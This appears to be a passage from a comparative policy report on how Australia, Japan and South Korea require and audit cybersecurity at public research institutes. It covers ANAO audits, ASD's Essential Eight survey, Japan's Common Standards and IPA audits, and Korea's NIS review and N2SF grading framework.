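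Neither CSIRO nor ANSTO appears in any of these audits, so the series offers no comparable account of how either protects its computers.

### Later audits

In 2019 the ANAO examined three of the 79 bodies outside the mandate: the Reserve Bank, Australia Post and ASC, a government-owned submarine company. The Reserve Bank and ASC had put all eight strategies in place, although neither was required to. Of the 17 bodies the ANAO had examined in five years, the bank was the most resilient and ASC tied for third. Australia Post had two of the Top Four in place, and by its own assessment its cyber risk was well above the level it would tolerate. It replied that it had already committed resources and had voluntarily adopted parts of the manual.

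The auditors warned that three bodies were too few to compare corporate with non-corporate entities. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that agencies protect themselves only when required to. A central bank has strong reasons of its own to invest in security, but it is unclear whether a research institute does too.

The 2021 audit covered nine bodies and tested the Top Four at seven. None of the seven had implemented all four. Three had reported that they fully met at least one strategy, and two of these reports were wrong. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had overstated its control of administrator accounts, and the Attorney-General's Department had overstated its patching of operating systems. The Attorney-General's Department was in charge of the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) at the time and had written the reporting rules. It replied that it had a robust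 framework and that the Top Four were only part of its defences. By the ANAO's count, 24 per cent of the non-corporate entities it had audited since 2014 had complied.

The 2021 report also contains less technical detail than earlier ones. ASD had advised the auditors that attackers use published weaknesses to choose targets, so the auditors gave the details privately to the agency heads. This is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders can no longer learn as much as they could about Geoscience Australia.

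The ANAO also checks cybersecurity in its yearly audits of government accounts, since an intruder in a finance system could alter the figures. For an earlier edition of its annual *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities*, it reviewed the finance and personnel systems of 18 agencies, including Defence and the tax office. Only one had applied the Essential Eight in full, according to FST Media. These reviews cover more large agencies than the special audits do, but they would not normally cover a research cluster.

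In 2024 the ANAO examined how AUSTRAC and Services Australia would cope with an intrusion. Both had passed earlier audits, AUSTRAC in 2016 and Services Australia in 2017, when it was called Human Services. Yet the ANAO found that neither was well placed to keep working or recover after a serious incident. Both made backups, but neither tested restoring them as part of its disaster recovery exercises. AUSTRAC did not collect all the logs that ASD's guidelines call for, and Services Australia had no process for analysing archived logs. The two agencies agreed to all 19 recommendations. An agency can evidently meet the Top Four and still be badly prepared for an intruder who gets past them.

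The most recent audit in the series, published in June 2026, found that the Department of Parliamentary Services fell short on seven of the eight strategies, according to Information Age's *Parliament House fails key cyber benchmarks*. The department provides computing to 4,817 users, including members of parliament and their staff, on nearly 11,000 devices. In 2019, intruders believed to be backed by China's government broke into its network and reached the systems of the main political parties. The president of the Senate said then that the department's "substantial strides" in its defences had limited the damage.

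The department had approved new systems whose risks exceeded its own stated tolerance. It had also lost many IT staff in the previous 18 months, IDM reports. The ANAO found that it had limited ability to apply controls to some of the people it serves. The department works for members of parliament, so it is poorly placed to give them orders. A research institute's computing centre has similar difficulty applying controls to visiting professors.

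The department accepted both of the ANAO's recommendations. It had begun reviewing its security governance in December 2025 and is now upgrading the network. The upgrade costs $40 million, according to iTnews' *Parliamentary Information and Cyber Resilience upgrade has $40m budget*.

### ASD's yearly survey

The audits are thorough but cover few bodies. In 2025, 180 bodies, or 94 per cent of the total, answered ASD's survey, but its evidence is much weaker because agencies grade themselves. Non-corporate entities must answer the survey, while corporate entities and Commonwealth companies can choose whether to. The results therefore include many bodies that are not required to reach Level Two.

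ASD's *Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture* (2023) notes that the 2023 survey was the first after Level Two became compulsory. That year, 25 per cent of entities reached Level Two on all eight strategies. The figure fell to 15 per cent in ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024), then rose to 22 per cent, or about 40 entities, in 2025. The 2025 figure includes entities that used compensating controls, according to ASD's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government’s cyber resilience*. Far more entities report compliance under the PSPF's own, looser system.

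The Australian Signals Directorate also publishes the share of entities at Level Two or higher on each strategy:

| Strategy | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| Patch operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Restrict administrative privileges | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Application control | 57% | 36% | 48% |
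| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| User application hardening | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Regular backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |

An agency's overall level is that of its weakest strategy, so the overall figure for 2025 could not exceed the 34 per cent for multi-factor authentication. The actual figure was 22 per cent, which is perhaps surprisingly high. If success on one strategy were unrelated to success on another, multiplying the eight percentages together shows that less than 1 per cent of agencies would have passed them all. Instead, a minority of agencies do nearly everything well, and most of the others fail on several strategies at once. This suggests that the main causes of failure lie in how an agency is run and funded, more than in the difficulty of any one control.

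#### The fall in 2024

ASD attributes the drop from 25 to 15 per cent mainly to its own revision of Level Two in November 2023, and the results by strategy largely support this. The share of agencies meeting the requirements for multi-factor authentication fell by 31 points in the year after ASD began to require a phishing-resistant method. Before that, some agencies had passed with security questions as a second factor. The share fell by 21 points for application control after ASD moved two requirements from Level Three to Level Two, and by 11 points for backups after ASD told agencies to decide what to back up based on its importance to their business.

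The strategies that improved fit the same explanation. Results for macro restrictions and both kinds of patching improved slightly in 2024, and the revision had given agencies more time to patch workstations. Agencies are unlikely to have become careless about passwords and backups while getting better at patching.

The survey's response rate also rose from 87 to 94 per cent, but this could have lowered the overall figure only from 25 to about 23 per cent, even if every additional respondent had failed.

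ASD did not change the model in 2024–25, so the rise from 15 to 22 per cent is a fairer measure of progress. Results improved for all eight strategies that year. Some of the gain may come from agencies learning how to answer the questions, but most of it is probably real improvement.

#### Incidents

In 2025, only 35 per cent of agencies said they told ASD about at least half of the intrusions and other incidents they saw, down from 42 per cent two years earlier. Only 62 per cent reported at least four-fifths of incidents to their own senior executives.

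The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) offers a fairly innocent explanation, which is that agencies have to report only significant incidents and some see many trivial ones. An agency that blocks a hundred phishing messages and reports one serious break-in has met its obligation, but it would score badly on this measure. Even so, ASD relies on these reports to warn other agencies about new methods of attack. It also contacted government entities 223 times in 2025 about possible malicious activity.

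ASD has some evidence that does not depend on agencies' answers. It regularly scans their internet-facing systems and has found that the share of government email domains with effective protection against forged messages has risen almost continuously since 2018, when it was 5 per cent. These scans cannot assess systems inside an agency's network. In 2024–25, ASD sent its own specialists to assess the maturity of only seven high-priority entities.

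The next survey report is due by the end of 2026. It was not among the new publications on ASD's website in early December.

### Why compliance is low

Agencies often blame a lack of money. In ASD's 2025 survey, 34 per cent gave a lack of dedicated funding as their main reason for keeping outdated systems. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* reports that, under the PSPF's separate reporting, 49 per cent of entities named limits on funding, resources or capability among their top security risks. But 91 per cent of entities in ASD's survey had planned security improvements, and 83 per cent of those had funded them. About three-quarters of all entities therefore had a funded plan, more than three times as many as had reached Level Two. Some of these plans may be too small or too recent to have had much effect.

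Agencies also partly decide for themselves how much to spend on security. The 2018 auditors found that all three agencies spent on immediate problems and had no documented plans or budgets for security beyond that financial year. At Geoscience Australia, they attributed the shortage of money to its managers' view of the agency's purpose.

In 2025, 59 per cent of entities said that old technology had made it harder to carry out the Essential Eight, down from 71 per cent a year earlier. Only 18 per cent said they kept it mainly because no viable replacement existed, which is probably the usual position of a laboratory with an old spectrometer. Another 16 per cent said replacing it had not been a priority. Old technology cannot be the only reason entities missed Level Two. Only 22 per cent of all entities reached that level, while 41 per cent did not report the problem, so at least 19 per cent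 of all entities missed Level Two without reporting it.

The rising standard explains the fall in 2024, and agencies can fairly complain about it, but it does not explain why compliance was already low. Three-quarters of entities did not reach Level Two in 2023, before ASD made it harder. The Top Four had been compulsory for about five years by the time of the 2018 audit, and ten of the 14 bodies examined by then had failed to meet them.

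The lack of any penalty probably matters more. The Australian National Audit Office concluded in 2018 that the framework relied on self-assessment and was not producing enough improvement. It recommended that the three responsible agencies set up a programme to verify what entities reported. The Attorney-General's Department agreed only in principle, and said verification was a matter for ASD's cyber security centre. ASD agreed, but said it was neither a regulator nor a compliance agency. Home Affairs promised to work with the other two on a method.

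Three years later, they had no process for verifying the reports. The ANAO then recommended that the government strengthen its arrangements for holding entities to account. All three agencies answered "noted", which did not commit them to act, though they had agreed, at least in principle, to every other recommendation addressed to them.

Ministers are supposed to hold their own agencies to account, but the auditors found this too weak to bring about improvement. Agencies also face limited public embarrassment because ASD publishes only combined results, arguing that naming weak agencies would make them targets. That is a serious concern for weaknesses inside a network, which an attacker cannot easily see, but less so for an unpatched web server, which anyone can find with a scan.

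It is hard to say how much a penalty would achieve. The three agencies that the parliamentary committee questioned in 2014 faced more public pressure than most, and only one of them met its own deadline. The Reserve Bank and ASC did well without a mandate. Geoscience Australia reported its failures accurately when doing so carried no penalty. Penalties might encourage agencies to report falsely, and the government would need many more independent checks to catch them.

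## What does Japan require of its research institutes, and who checks?

Japan's baseline covers its main public research institutes, including those most like CSIRO. Each institute must write its own rules on a long list of subjects, and those rules must be at least as strict as a national standard. The baseline doesn't set patching deadlines or maturity levels, as the Essential Eight does. A public agency audits roughly a third of the covered bodies each year but publishes very little of what it finds.

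### The law and the pension breach

The legal basis for Japan's requirements is the Basic Act on Cybersecurity of 2014. It set up a Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters in the cabinet, according to *サイバーセキュリティ政策の動向*, a survey of government policy by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Headquarters sets security standards for government bodies and evaluates how well they follow them.

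In 2015, staff at the Japan Pension Service opened emails containing malicious software, and intruders copied about 1.25 million records. The service runs the public pension system but is a corporation separate from the ministry responsible for pensions. Many other public bodies outside the ministries held equally sensitive data. In April 2016, parliament amended the Basic Act to extend the government's network monitoring, security audits and incident investigations to such bodies.

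The amended Act applies to every public body with the legal form of an independent administrative agency, which a ministry oversees but does not run from day to day. It also applies to "designated corporations", other public corporations, such as the Pension Service, that the Headquarters picks individually.

The Headquarters commissions much of this work from the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). Under *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構 令和７年度計画* (2025), its plan for the year to March 2026, IPA monitors the agencies' systems and audits their security. IPA is itself an independent administrative agency, so it has to follow the same rules as the agencies it audits.

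### Which research bodies must comply

Japan's large research institutes are national research and development agencies, a type of independent administrative agency. They include RIKEN (which works in most of the natural sciences), the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) and the space agency JAXA. The Act covers the whole legal class, so they must all comply. Being separate legal persons does not exempt them, whereas CSIRO's separate legal personality takes it outside Australia's mandate.

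National universities and the inter-university research institutes appear to be outside both the mandatory standards and IPA's audits, because they are neither independent administrative agencies nor designated corporations. Each university is a national university corporation, a form created by a separate 2003 law. That law also governs the institutes, which run shared facilities such as particle accelerators and include the National Institute of Informatics. Under the Basic Act, universities are expected only to make their own efforts on cybersecurity. The National Institute of Informatics publishes model rules for them, based partly on the national standards, which each university may adopt as it sees fit.

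This boundary is easier to justify than Australia's, because universities have their own claim to autonomy, but it still divides Japanese research. A scientist with posts at both RIKEN and a national university may handle the same data under audited rules in one laboratory and unaudited rules in the other.

Being covered by the requirements has not kept intruders out. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' slides *地方公共団体におけるサイバーセキュリティ対策について* list intrusions at JAXA between 2021 and 2024 as thefts of sensitive information, alongside the 2023 theft of emails from NISC, the cabinet centre that then ran the whole system.

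### The layers of the Common Standards

The Common Standards are a set of documents. A short norm at the top sets out the general principles and who must comply, and the standards themselves, below it, list the measures each body must take. The Headquarters adopts both. The cabinet's cybersecurity office then issues guidelines that explain each measure and give ways of meeting it.

Each agency writes its own policy to fit its work and systems. The policy may go further than the Common Standards but must not fall below them. Most of the practical detail belongs in the operating rules and step-by-step procedures under the policy.

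The current edition dates from 2023, and IPA still used it for its audits in the year to March 2026. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed a revision of it in *令和８年度のスケジュール案について* (2026), its draft schedule for the year to March 2027. Two lawyers singled out four documents from the Headquarters' meeting of 31 July 2026, and a new edition was not among them, so the 2023 edition was probably still in force in early December.

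The 2023 revision, which the ministry summarised for local governments in *NISC政府統一基準（令和５年度）の改定に係る対応について* (2023), dealt mainly with risks that reach an agency through other organisations. Contracts must now require suppliers to protect government information with specific measures, such as access limits, logging and monitoring, and the agency must ensure these stay in place throughout the contract. The drafters used American guidance from NIST as their model. Agencies must also do more to look for vulnerabilities when they put a server or workstation into service, and prepare to restore systems after attacks, assuming some will succeed.

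The guidelines change more often than the standards. A partial revision in July 2024 covered six subjects, including networked devices such as cameras and sensors, the components inside software, and employees' use of their own devices, according to the ministry's *政府機関等のサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準群の改定に伴う対応* (2024). Networked and personal devices matter particularly to laboratories, which have many instruments on their networks and many visitors with laptops. The ministry's *ガイドライン改定（令和8年3月）のポイントについて* (2026) mentions that another partial revision, in September 2025, dealt with attacks that abuse the settings of the domain name system, which directs internet users to the right server.

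### From national rule to internal rule

The National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE), which investigates consumer product accidents and assesses chemicals, publishes its internal information security standard. The twelfth edition, *情報セキュリティ対策基準* (2026), has been current since 31 March 2026 and has 110 articles. It shows how an agency applies the national text and how much the agency's own standard still leaves undecided.

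#### Grading information

NITE's staff grade information when they create it or receive it from outside. They grade confidentiality from 1 to 3. Grade 3 is for information comparable to what a ministry would handle as a secret document, grade 2 is for other information that NITE could probably withhold under the disclosure law for independent administrative agencies, and grade 1 is for everything else. Integrity and availability have two grades each. The higher grade applies if altering or losing the information could infringe people's rights or cause more than slight disruption to NITE's work.

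The grades matter most for storage. Staff must keep grade 3 information on machines that connect neither to the internet nor to any system connected to it. They must also encrypt the information and protect the machine against theft. If NITE handles such information the same way a ministry does, it may apply the ministry's measures instead. The ban on internet connections does not apply to grade 2, which probably covers most unpublished research.

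Japan's rule that the most sensitive data must stay offline is stronger than anything in the Essential Eight at Level Two, which has no such rule. But whether a file is kept offline depends on the person who grades it. Someone who thinks a colleague graded a file too low has to raise it with that colleague or the colleague's superior. Copies inherit the original's confidentiality grade, so a grading mistake can spread to them. The rules set no specific grade for model weights, and an institute that put them in grade 2 could keep them on a cluster connected to the internet.

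#### Controlled areas and outside companies

NITE divides its premises into controlled areas. The standard calls for lockable doors or partitions, and for entry checks that also aim to prevent misconduct by people authorized to be there. The manager of each area chooses the exact measures, considering the surroundings, the work and the information. Staff who bring in outsiders must make sure those visitors follow the area's rules. Anyone who takes grade 3 information out of a controlled area must encrypt it and use a method of transport specified by the section's security manager.

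Before NITE gives a contractor information, it has to decide which information it may share and what kind of company may receive it. If the information is in grade 2 or 3, the contractor signs a confidentiality agreement. NITE then checks regularly that the contractor is keeping its promises, and at the end confirms that the contractor has returned or erased all the information. Similar checks on its IT contractor might have helped Geoscience Australia.

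NITE must, in principle, choose cloud services for grade 2 or 3 information from ISMAP, a government list that had 98 services at the end of March 2026. IPA runs the assessments behind the list. NITE must also specify the countries in which the provider may store the data. The concern in the national guidelines is that a foreign authority could force a data centre to hand over information without a fair and transparent procedure.

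#### Software, log-ins and logs

The manager responsible for a system must decide which software is acceptable on workstations and prohibit the rest. This resembles Australia's application control, and it would cause the same trouble for scientists who write their own programs. However, NITE's text does not require the computer itself to block other software, so a manager might rely on an instruction to staff and periodic inspections. The standard does require regular surveys of all the software in use.

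NITE's managers must also deal with published vulnerabilities in workstation software. The article sets no time limit like Australia's 48 hours, so an auditor would have to check whether a lower-level rule sets one, and then decide whether it is reasonable.

Under the standard, when NITE builds a system, the manager must write requirements for authentication, access limits, administrator rights, encryption and log management. These must also cover monitoring, including decrypting traffic where necessary to inspect it. NITE keeps records of maintenance work so that it can trace improper access afterwards. Other articles cover targeted attacks and zero trust.

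The Common Standards require each body to have an incident response team, usually called a CSIRT. NITE's standard also requires the managers of individual systems to write procedures for responding to failures and accidents and for restoring a system that has stopped. They must do the same for cloud services.

Many of NITE's articles require a senior official to write further rules, such as how to choose equipment, when to use the cloud, and what protection each class of system needs. Like NIST, NITE classifies systems by the damage an incident would do, and applies stricter measures to the more important ones. The Japanese approach lets an institute with unusual machines write sensible rules for them, but it also makes compliance harder to compare, because two institutes can both follow the Common Standards while patching at very different speeds.

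Rules about handling information also do little to stop someone with legitimate access from misusing it. NITE's staff, for example, may use information only as far as their duties require. In February 2025 a court convicted a former researcher at a national research and development agency of leaking trade-secret research data to a foreign company. IPA's *情報セキュリティ白書2025* (2025), its annual security white paper, lists the case among the year's main incidents.

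### IPA's audits

In a management audit, IPA compares an agency's rules and organisation with the Common Standards, checks whether staff follow the rules, and advises the agency on what to improve. IPA also runs penetration tests. A follow-up examines what an agency has done about the findings of an earlier audit.

In the year to March 2026, IPA reported to the government on 33 management audits, 22 penetration tests and 15 follow-ups, according to its review of its own performance, *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構の令和７年度における業務の実績に関する評価* (2026). Japan has just under 90 independent administrative agencies and nine designated corporations, so at this rate each would have a management audit about once every three years. This is more systematic than the Australian National Audit Office's special audits, which examine only a few bodies at a time.

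IPA planned penetration tests at 11 more bodies, but they did not take place because it had to cancel part of a contract after a subcontractor broke its terms. The Cabinet Secretariat then suspended IPA from its tenders for failing to deliver. IPA reports that it told the government as soon as it found the breach of contract, and that the government considered its response prompt and sincere.

Losing a third of the planned penetration tests is serious because they are the part of the audit that depends least on documents the agency has written itself. Much of the Japanese system consists of rules about the rules agencies must write, and an agency can pass a management audit on all of these while running a badly configured server.

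#### How a follow-up works

IPA hires private firms to help with follow-ups. The procedure appears in the tender documents for one such contract, IPA's *「2025年度独立行政法人等に対するフォローアップの実施支援業務（その2）（7法人）」に係る一般競争入札（総合評価落札方式）入札説明書* (2025). This contract covered seven bodies. Another covered eight, and a firm that won it could not also win the seven-body contract.

The firm first reads the earlier audit reports and the agency's plan for fixing the problems. It then lists the evidence it needs, usually 20 to 40 documents, which the agency takes two to four weeks to supply. For each finding, the firm and IPA agree on what to check and whether to check it through documents, an interview or a site visit.

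Next, the firm and IPA's staff interview the agency together. IPA expected to hold these interviews in person at about two of the seven bodies, for around half a day each, and online with the others. The firm drafts a report that sets out each original finding, what the agency has done or plans to do about it, and further advice. The agency has about a week to point out factual errors.

A request for 20 to 40 documents would probably have exposed the inaccurate self-assessment by the National Archives of Australia. But a follow-up consists mostly of paperwork and conversation. An agency could show a sound new patching procedure while its servers remained unpatched, and the follow-up would miss this unless someone asked to see the servers' records.

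The contract also applies the baseline to the auditing firm, which must protect what it learns in line with the Common Standards, accept security audits by IPA and report the nationality of everyone who works on the contract. The firm may not subcontract any of the work. These precautions make sense because a collection of audit reports on Japanese public agencies would be very useful to an attacker.

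#### What the public learns

IPA sends its individual reports to the government, along with an overall report that proposes ways to raise security across all the agencies. Its published review gives the number of audits but no names and no compliance rate. Even in the tender, IPA disclosed only that there were seven bodies, and the winning firm would learn their names after signing the contract. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether RIKEN or AIST had an audit in a given year, or how it went.

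Like ASD, IPA has a good reason to keep the details of individual agencies secret. But ASD still publishes totals, and IPA could do the same without exposing any agency. For example, it could publish the share of agencies with a serious finding, or the share of findings that agencies had fixed by the follow-up.

IPA's measures of its own security work do not fill this gap. One of the main ones is a satisfaction survey of the government bodies it works with. For the year to March 2026, 32 of 34 responses were in the top two of four categories, against a target of two-thirds. Another is the number of large-scale cyberattacks serious enough for the prime minister's office to set up a crisis liaison office, and there were none. Neither figure shows whether the agencies IPA audited became harder to break into.

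The 2026 edition of the government's yearly cybersecurity report reviews what the government did under its policies in the previous fiscal year and sets priorities for the next one. Because it mainly describes programmes, a reader who wanted to compare research institutes would need something closer to an Australian audit report.

Japan's Board of Audit could write such a report. The constitution makes it independent of the cabinet, and it examines the accounts of ministries and independent administrative agencies, reports to parliament and names the bodies it criticises. But its main subject is public money, and the Basic Act gives the security audits to the Headquarters, which has passed them to IPA. Unlike the ANAO, IPA is commissioned by the government whose agencies it examines.

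A bad audit seems to lead to advice and perhaps a follow-up. In its account of the year's audits, IPA records no penalty for any agency, and the only sanction it mentions is its own suspension. Ministers could also apply some pressure, since they rate independent administrative agencies every year against plans that can include information security, as IPA's does. It is hard to say how much a poor security record would affect an institute's rating compared with its scientific results.

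### The new cybersecurity office

NISC became the National Cybersecurity Office (NCO) on 1 July 2025. The prime minister now chairs the Headquarters, and every cabinet minister is a member. The head of NCO holds the new post of cabinet cyber officer. The government wanted a stronger central body because it was preparing for "active cyber defence", which will allow the police and the armed forces to break into servers used in attacks and disable them.

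Most of the legislation on active cyber defence, which parliament passed in May 2025, concerns essential infrastructure such as power and telecommunications, but two changes matter more to research agencies. First, as IPA explains in its white paper, the Headquarters gained the task of evaluating the actual state of cybersecurity in government bodies. This could shift attention from the quality of agencies' rules to the condition of their systems. Second, NICT, itself a research institute under the baseline, gained a role in monitoring government systems for malicious activity and analysing what it finds.

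The government had already begun to collect evidence independently of agencies' own reports. In July 2024, NISC started a programme to find weaknesses in government bodies' internet-facing systems. Like ASD's scans, it covers only what is visible from outside.

#### The decisions of July 2026

On 31 July 2026 the Headquarters adopted several documents, which Shimizu and Ishikawa (2026) summarise for the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定*. One of them, whose name is easily confused with that of the Common Standards, sets standards for critical infrastructure in 16 sectors, which include electricity, finance and hospitals but not research.

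The decision that most directly concerns research institutes is a basic policy on threat hunting. Ordinary security tools respond to activity that matches a known sign of attack. In threat hunting, specialists assume that an intruder may already be inside and look for traces the tools have missed, such as an administrator account that is active at odd hours. Under the policy, the organisations that should do this include independent administrative agencies, designated corporations, and private companies whose loss of important information could seriously harm the country.

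Threat hunting could catch an intruder on internal servers. Australia's Level Two does not require agencies to analyse the logs from those servers. The Japanese government plans to offer training, practical exercises and its own analysis of attackers' methods. Shimizu and Ishikawa describe these as support and don't mention any requirement to hunt for threats, so the effect will depend on whether institutes have staff to send to the training.

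Project YATA-Shield is the government's response to advanced AI. It treats the possible misuse of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as an unprecedented threat, and includes warnings to infrastructure operators and work to find and fix vulnerabilities. Research agencies are not its main audience, but they use much of the same software and would benefit from any fixes vendors make. The government also plans to strengthen the AI Safety Institute, which IPA hosts, and in early 2026 IPA began asking ministries to lend it staff.

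The government's plan for 2026 also includes universities, but proposes only that they share staff, expertise and infrastructure to improve their security. It groups them with local governments, small companies and the medical sector.

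## How does Korea's intelligence service supervise state research institutes?

South Korea gives one agency most of the tasks that Australia and Japan divide among several. The National Intelligence Service (NIS), which also collects intelligence abroad and works against foreign spies at home, writes the security rules for public bodies. It reviews plans for their computer systems, approves the security products they buy, oversees the monitoring of their networks and inspects many of these bodies every year. It names the bodies when it publishes their grades, which neither ASD nor IPA does. But the groups it currently grades do not include the government's main science institutes.

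### The law behind the supervision

The National Intelligence Service (NIS) Act requires the agency to prevent and respond to cyberattacks on public bodies. Parliament added this duty in December 2020, and a presidential decree issued that month sets out what it involves. The decree's current version, the NIS's *Regulations on Cybersecurity Services* (2024), covers guidelines, preventive measures, training, self-checks, evaluation, monitoring, warnings and the investigation of incidents.

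Most of the practical rules are in the NIS's basic cybersecurity guidelines for public bodies. The agency can revise these without going back to parliament, much as ASD can redefine Level Two. In May 2026 it made minimum levels of security staffing and spending compulsory, whereas public bodies previously only had to try to meet them. *국정원, 국가·공공기관 사이버보안 평가 강화* (Bang, 2026, ZDNet Korea) reports that a public body must now have security staff equal to at least 10 per cent of its IT staff and a security budget of at least 15 per cent of its IT budget.

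The Essential Eight has no such rule on security's share of the IT budget, although Australian agencies often blame a lack of money for poor compliance. But a fixed share may suit research institutes badly. A new supercomputer could double an institute's IT budget for a year without doubling its security needs. An institute that spends too little on IT overall can also meet the requirement while spending very little on security.

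The decree covers more of the research system than the Australian and Japanese mandates do. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026), explains that the NIS takes preventive measures for state agencies, public institutions, schools and government-funded research institutes. Korea's science institutes are not exempt, even though they are separate legal persons, as CSIRO is.

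Universities follow at least some of the same procedures. Geumgang University's security rules (2026), for example, put its head of IT support in charge of security reviews for new projects, checks on security products, monitoring and incident response.

The NIS is responsible for analysing threats to the public sector, while the science ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) cover the private sector, according to the NCSI, an international index of national cybersecurity. A company that spins off from an institute therefore deals with different authorities, even if it keeps the same building and data.

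### The ministry and the research council

The Ministry of Science and ICT and the National Research Council of Science and Technology sit between the NIS and most science institutes. The council's role comes from a separate law on government-funded science institutes. According to the Korea Institute of Industrial Technology's copy of the 2013 version, the law makes the institutes legal persons funded by government contributions and their own income, and requires a research council to support and manage them. The council handles budgets and performance, and the ministry passes down security rules and checks that institutes follow them.

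An amendment proposed at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), one of the largest institutes, shows how changes in government rules lead to changes in an institute's own rules. A presidential directive on protecting secrets changed on 19 March 2020, and the science ministry changed its rules on 31 March. ETRI's *보안업무요령 개정(안)* then proposed matching changes to the institute's internal rules, including the wording of forms.

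The ETRI rules also cover people, which the Essential Eight barely does. Before the institute can have a foreigner's background checked, it needs a copy of their passport, a signed security pledge and a criminal-record certificate from their home country's authorities. The check may catch someone with a known history of wrongdoing, but it does little to stop a researcher with a clean record who decides to copy data a year later.

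The science ministry can also influence security through the research it funds. The *국가연구개발사업 보안대책* (2023), a notice on security in national research projects, applies across nine ministries and agencies, including those for education, agriculture and the environment. Unlike the NIS's rules, which apply by organisation, these apply by project, so they can cover a university laboratory or a company that takes public money.

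### Review before a system exists

An institute that wants a new computer system has to ask for a security review (보안성 검토) while it is still planning. It usually sends the request through its ministry, describing the data the system will hold, the network, the products it intends to buy, and how the contractor's staff will get access. The NIS reviews the more important projects itself and leaves many routine ones to the ministry or the institute. The reviewer sends back the changes it wants, and the institute writes them into the specification before it hires a contractor.

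The Australian and Japanese systems rely less on checks at this stage. Early review has an advantage because moving a database behind another firewall costs almost nothing during design compared with after installation. Geoscience Australia might have had fewer problems with its contractor if someone had examined the arrangement before the agency signed it.

The drawback is that the reviewer approves a plan, and the system may later depart from it. A payroll system will probably match its plan for years, but researchers on a computing cluster install packages and write programs every day. Six months after the review, the cluster may run mostly software that no reviewer considered.

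### Approved products and encryption

Public bodies can buy a firewall, VPN or access-control system only if there is evidence that it is secure, such as a certificate under the international Common Criteria scheme or a Korean security function certificate (보안기능확인서), which is issued after laboratory tests against the NIS's requirements. Encryption that protects important information needs separate approval. Geumgang University's security rules, which it repealed in 2022, defined security systems for state use as encryption equipment and programs that the NIS director had approved for protecting secrets and other important material.

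Part of the testing expertise comes from the National Security Research Institute, which is itself government-funded. In 2026 it advertised for researchers to look for vulnerabilities in security products (국가보안기술연구소, 2026). Japan's IPA is in a similar position.

Central testing spares each institute from judging products itself, which few could do well, but it also delays updates. A vendor that adds a function to an approved product has had to have the product tested again, including parts that had already passed. Park (2026) reported in the Electronic Times article *국정원, 보안제품 중복 시험 줄인다* that the NIS is considering having laboratories test only the new function and whatever it affects. The NIS plans to have the details ready by the middle of 2027. Until then, an institute may have to choose between an approved version and a better one that has not yet been approved.

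Attackers can also get in through an approved product, because security software tends to have extensive rights on the machines it protects. Korean websites have long required users to install plug-ins to log in with digital certificates, and Bang reports that attackers have often exploited these plug-ins' excessive rights. In May 2026 the NIS told public bodies to keep compulsory plug-ins to a minimum.

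The agency also plans to track the components of software that public bodies buy. *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축* (Bang, 2026) describes a system due in 2027 that will hold a software bill of materials, or list of components, for products and government systems. A national vulnerability database, due in 2028, will cover both open-source and commercial software. This would help institutes find flaws in scientific packages built on dozens of third-party components, provided that someone at the institute knows which packages are running.

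### Network separation

For years, Korea's central technical rule was network separation. Digital Today's *KISA steps up support for public sector N2SF adoption* explains that public bodies kept the work network, which handles sensitive data, apart from the internet. In the strict version, each employee has two computers on separate cables. In the cheaper version, one computer reaches the internet through a virtual machine that cannot access local files. Files that must move between the networks go through a controlled gateway, which scans them and records who moved them.

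Network separation works against some attacks that the Essential Eight can only make harder. If an employee opens a malicious attachment on the internet side, the intruder lands on a machine with little worth stealing. An intruder who does reach the work network still has to get the data out, and a slow, monitored gateway is a poor route for a large file such as model weights.

But the networks are never completely separate, because staff working from home need a VPN, contractors need maintenance access, and software updates have to come from outside. In October 2025 the interior ministry acknowledged that hackers had got into the government's administrative network, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026). Staff who believe that separation protects them may also leave machines on the inner network unpatched, which would let an intruder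 who reaches it do much more damage.

The rule is a daily nuisance for researchers, who constantly download papers, code and datasets, work with colleagues abroad, and increasingly want to use cloud computing and AI models. On a fully separated network, a scientist may read about a new program on one machine, download it, send it through the gateway and wait, then discover that it needs ten more files. People find ways around rules like that, such as working on a private laptop with a home connection, which has no network separation.

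### Three grades of data

According to Bang (2026), in *대규모 국가·공공 정보화 사업에 N2SF 적용한다*, the NIS replaced Article 40 of its guidelines, the separation requirement, with the National Network Security Framework (N2SF) on 1 May 2026. Under N2SF, the level of protection depends on the information's grade. Grade C (classified) covers state secrets and matters such as defence and diplomacy, grade S (sensitive) covers information that a body would not normally disclose, and grade O covers open information.

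An institute first lists and grades its information and systems. A system generally takes the grade of the most important information in it. The institute then identifies how an attacker might reach the system, chooses from a catalogue of about 300 controls and checks whether the chosen controls are enough. The catalogue includes limits on administrators and on which programs may run, both of which are also in the Essential Eight. The framework also allows for newer equipment that passes data between grades under fixed rules.

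An institute might have a public climate dataset, unpublished results and a military contract. Under uniform separation, all three might sit on the same internal network. Under N2SF, the public data can go to a commercial cloud service, the unpublished results get strict access rules and protection against leaks, and the military work stays isolated. Park (2026), in *AI 활용 넓히고 보안은 강화…N2SF 전환 속도내야*, describes this as redesigning separation around the importance of information, not abolishing it.

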